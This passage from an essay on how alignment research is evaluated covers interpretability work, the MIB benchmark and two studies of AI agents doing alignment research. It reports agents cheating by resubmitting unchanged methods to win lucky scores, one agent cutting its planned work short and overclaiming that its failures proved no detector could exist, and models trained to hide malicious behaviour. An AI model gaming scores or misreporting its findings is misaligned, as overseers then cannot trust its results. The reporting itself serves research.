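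If the second, simpler explanation were right, replacing the representation of France should change the answer about as often as replacing that of Paris. Gurnee and colleagues found that replacing France worked significantly better in the middle layers. Nanda also replicated their core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model whose parameters are public. On some of the prompts he examined with that model, the two replacements worked about equally well, so the second explanation may still be right in some cases.

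Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory, proposed further tests, such as showing a model images of gradually increasing contrast to see whether its workspace switches on suddenly. In people, a faint image either enters awareness or doesn't, and brain activity changes suddenly at the threshold. Gurnee and colleagues later added analyses using ambiguous evidence, which found that the early layers preserved the ambiguity while the workspace quickly settled on one reading. Dehaene and Naccache still think the sudden change "remains to be fully demonstrated".

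Anthropic chose the commentators, and two of them had helped create the theory behind the work, so their enthusiasm is weaker evidence than a replication by someone at a rival company. But the exchange resembles Kuhn's normal science more closely than most benchmark research does. Researchers had definite expectations from the theory, so a failed prediction would have surprised them and needed explanation. Nanda accepted the main result but declined to judge the comparison with the brain, and Kuhn's account allows for such partial agreement.

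Gurnee and colleagues also used the theory to design a new kind of training. If a model reasons with representations of things it might say, changing what it would say should change how it reasons. They trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted it, although they had not trained that directly. When they removed the new representations, most of the improvement disappeared.

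For safety, the most useful test is whether the lens can expose a hidden fault. Gurnee and colleagues tried it on two models trained to misbehave. The lens picked out the words "secretly" and "trick" in a model prone to writing malicious code. Someone who already knows the fault will notice such words more easily. Nanda expects the lens to help auditors think of hypotheses, but also to miss important things and produce many false positives.

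### Benchmarks for explanations

The weakness of judging work this way is that researchers can find an attractive story in almost any complicated system. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of interpretability, says the field has no accepted metrics for whether an explanation is faithful, complete or useful, which makes its explanations less reliable. Some researchers have responded by building benchmarks.

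*MIB* (2025), the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, lets researchers compare methods directly. Part of it tests whether a method can find causal variables that are known in advance. For example, a model that works out (3 + 4) × 2 might first calculate 7. To check whether a method has found where the model stores that 7, researchers can replace the value there with the 5 from a problem that begins with 2 + 3. If the location is right, the answer should change from 14 to 10. They can repeat this on many sums and count how often each method produces the expected change.

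The results in *MIB* supported attribution methods, which estimate how much each part of a model contributed to its answer. They were less favourable to sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a long list, and cast doubt on how useful these features are for finding known variables. *MIB* helped researchers much as DARPA's speech contests had, by giving them evidence against a popular method.

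But someone has to know the variable before the test can begin, and auditors mostly want to find things nobody has thought of. A method could do badly on known variables and still suggest a useful idea about an unexpected one. The global workspace research shows how the two aims differ. Gurnee and colleagues compared their lens numerically with an older one, which persuaded Nanda that theirs was better, but he found that result much less interesting than the evidence that the workspace exists.

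The benchmark's designers call it a "living benchmark" and intend to keep changing it as methods improve. This should make the field less likely to settle on a poor measure, though it also makes scores from different years harder to compare.

### Work that nobody can test yet

Carlsmith sorts research by how people check it. The table gives his three categories, with examples from alignment.

| Category | How people judge the work | Examples |
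|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | They see whether a measure improved | Reducing how often a model flatters users or games its reward |
| Normal science | They use experiments or formal proof | Testing whether weak supervision can bring out a strong model's abilities |
| Conceptual research | They think and argue about it | Clarifying what agency is, identifying possible dangers, planning an overall strategy |

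Carlsmith uses "normal science" more broadly than Kuhn did. He counts Einstein's theory of relativity as normal science, along with ordinary laboratory work, because physicists could check it with mathematics and observation, whereas Kuhn considered it a revolution. Much of what Carlsmith calls "number go up" is also puzzle-solving of a kind Kuhn would have recognised. The two classifications are useful for different purposes, since Kuhn asked whether scientists question their framework and Carlsmith asks whether they could find out that they are wrong.

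Mathematical work on alignment can fall into more than one of these categories. Other mathematicians can check a proof about an idealised agent, so the proof belongs with normal science. But a correct proof does not answer the conceptual question of whether its definition of an agent fits the systems companies will build.

Carlsmith thinks people have a much weaker record of judging conceptual work than empirical work, citing persistent disagreements in philosophy and politics. He still thinks alignment researchers need conceptual work, because arguing that a model is safe requires combining very different pieces of evidence, and no experiment can confirm the conclusion before people have to rely on it.

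Conceptual questions can also become experimental ones. When people first discussed whether a model might deceive its trainers, no model was capable enough to test the idea on. Researchers can now study versions of it in real models. Evaluation awareness has a similar history. The early arguments were useful because they gave researchers something to look for once models were capable enough.

### Should alignment seek a paradigm?

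Hendrycks and Woodside called the older theoretical work "pre-paradigmatic", and many people in the field use the word as a complaint. In a field with a paradigm, such as computational complexity theory, a trained reader can usually tell what kind of result a new paper contains and why it matters. To judge an alignment paper in the same way, readers often need to know who wrote it and which school the author belongs to. Some researchers want alignment to become a normal science so that people can build on one another's work more easily.

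Others think the field should not hurry to adopt a single paradigm. If it adopted a theory of some basic idea, such as agency, in the hope that fully understanding it would make the solution obvious, that theory might be badly suited to the questions that later seem fundamental. The first theory in a science often is, and replacing it can take decades. If researchers instead fixed what they mean by "AI" and "well-behaved" and worked on the resulting problem, they would make steady progress, but perhaps on a problem that had little to do with the systems people build. Those who hold this view think several paradigms should coexist and researchers should state which assumptions they are using.

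John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who works mainly on theory, argued in 2024 that researchers already choose problems because they are tractable. If he is right, much empirical alignment research resembles searching for lost keys under LeCun's street light. The experiments are easy to run and publish, but the hard part of the problem may be elsewhere.

Empirical researchers can reply that people who work without feedback have often gone wrong for a long time without knowing it. *There is no royal road to alignment*, an essay by a philosopher of science, partly supports them. It agrees that AI safety has no paradigm yet, but recommends speeding up the research by doing more empirical work, building more models and testing them. The philosopher had hoped that the history of science would offer a shortcut, but concludes that it doesn't.

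This reply is a good reason to seek feedback, but it doesn't answer Wentworth, because feedback on the wrong problem is not much help. Carlsmith suggests one way to make conceptual work easier to test. Researchers could put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and see whether AI assistance helps those people do better. As with planting a fault in a model, researchers create a small case with a known answer to learn how far they can trust their judgement when the answer is unknown. This test would show which methods catch planted mistakes, but it might not show which ones catch mistakes that everyone makes.

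Kuhn's terms may also be a poor guide for a field with a practical goal. The scientists he described wanted to understand nature and could leave a difficult problem to a later generation. Alignment researchers want a particular technology to behave well, possibly within a few years. They might succeed with several unrelated techniques and no common theory, as engineers sometimes do, or complete an excellent theory too late to use it. *There is no royal road to alignment*, by contrast, treats building powerful AI quickly as engineering and making it safe as a science in which theory comes first. If that is right, Kuhn's account is more relevant, but researchers have less reason to expect to finish in time.

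### Agents that work for a score

AI agents can now do some alignment research, and which parts people can hand over to them depends partly on how easily people can check the work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents ten faults to reduce, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks. All ten already had public benchmarks. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a way to train a small model, trained it for about half an hour on one chip, received its scores on several benchmarks, and tried again.

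The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

A model that rose from 0.6 to 0.8 had therefore closed half the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies n results together and takes the nth root. Suppose one method closes 90 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, while another closes 50 per cent on all three. The first has the higher ordinary average, 60 per cent to 50, but its geometric mean is zero, so an agent could not make up for complete failure on one test by doing well on the others. The researchers also rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's scores on general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

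For all ten faults, the leading method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing mostly reduced the fault in longer conversations with an automated auditor, and they still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But when agents optimised for a single benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests, so the variety of the tests seems to have been important to the result.

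Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced researchers to propose methods for seven of the faults. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing a score. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 noisy ones, so it partly reflects luck. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of getting a higher score by luck.

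### Agents with an open question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central questions of two unpublished papers to agents that also ran on Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about how language models represent different characters and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect changes in the data given to a certain kind of model. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs and extra computing power for experiments. The original researchers then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

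They scored the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and their first ideas resembled the researchers' own. But they gave up on those ideas after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. One agent had planned to spend 36 to 48 hours exploring three methods and stopped after five hours. The other failed to build a detector, then claimed that its few unsuccessful attempts showed no such detector could exist.

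AI reviewers pointed out many of the weaknesses that the human experts did. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than starting again, and both finished with more than half of their running-cost budget unspent. The agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft. Kirgis and colleagues note that they can't tell whether this means AI can recognise bad research, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have given the same verdicts.

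The agents did find that training a model on only the style of misaligned answers did not make it misbehave more widely, which adds an interesting detail to the kind of effect that Betley and colleagues reported. Another run on the second question, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, had many of the same problems, so the failures were probably not specific to one model or setup.

### What the two studies support

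Both studies used Claude Opus 4.8 in their main experiments, so a difference in the underlying model does not explain why one succeeded and the other failed. Kuhn's account suggests that the difference lay in how the problems were defined. Chen and colleagues' agents received puzzles from people who had already decided what a fault was and how to measure it, while Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer. Giving Chen and colleagues' agents a human idea to start from made little difference, perhaps because the scores already gave them enough direction.

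The two studies also differed in ways unrelated to benchmarks. Chen and colleagues' agents could learn from about 150 scored attempts on each fault, while Kirgis and colleagues' agents each had to produce one finished paper. Beating an untrained model is also easier than satisfying experts at a leading conference. To isolate the effect of a score, someone would have to give the same agents the same problem with and without one.

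Two open questions are also too few to show what agents can do in general. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the study's leaders were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, and they plan to repeat the work with newer models and more papers. Chen and colleagues measured only ten faults and did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

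Bowkis and colleagues also worry about how researchers will combine the evidence from many studies. Even if every result is correct, researchers could wrongly conclude that a model is safe. Suppose each of five tests misses 10 per cent of dangerous models. If the misses are independent, all five tests will miss only one dangerous model in 100,000. But if the tests share an assumption that is false for one dangerous model in 20, and all of them fail when it is false, they will all miss at least 5 per cent of dangerous models. Agents built from the same model may share such assumptions more often than people do.

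Carlsmith is more hopeful because he thinks automated experiments could improve the ways people check conceptual work. For instance, agents could run many tests of AI-assisted review before anyone relied on it to judge a safety argument. These tests would help most with mistakes that researchers can reproduce in cases where they already know the answer.

Cost gives people a reason to prefer problems that can be scored. Chen and colleagues paid about $4 an hour to run an agent and $150 an hour for a human researcher. They suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine what the agents find. They acknowledge that agents have nothing to work towards when a fault is too new or too rare to have a benchmark. One remedy they propose is a program that turns a few examples of a new fault into a realistic test, but someone would still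 have to discover the fault first.
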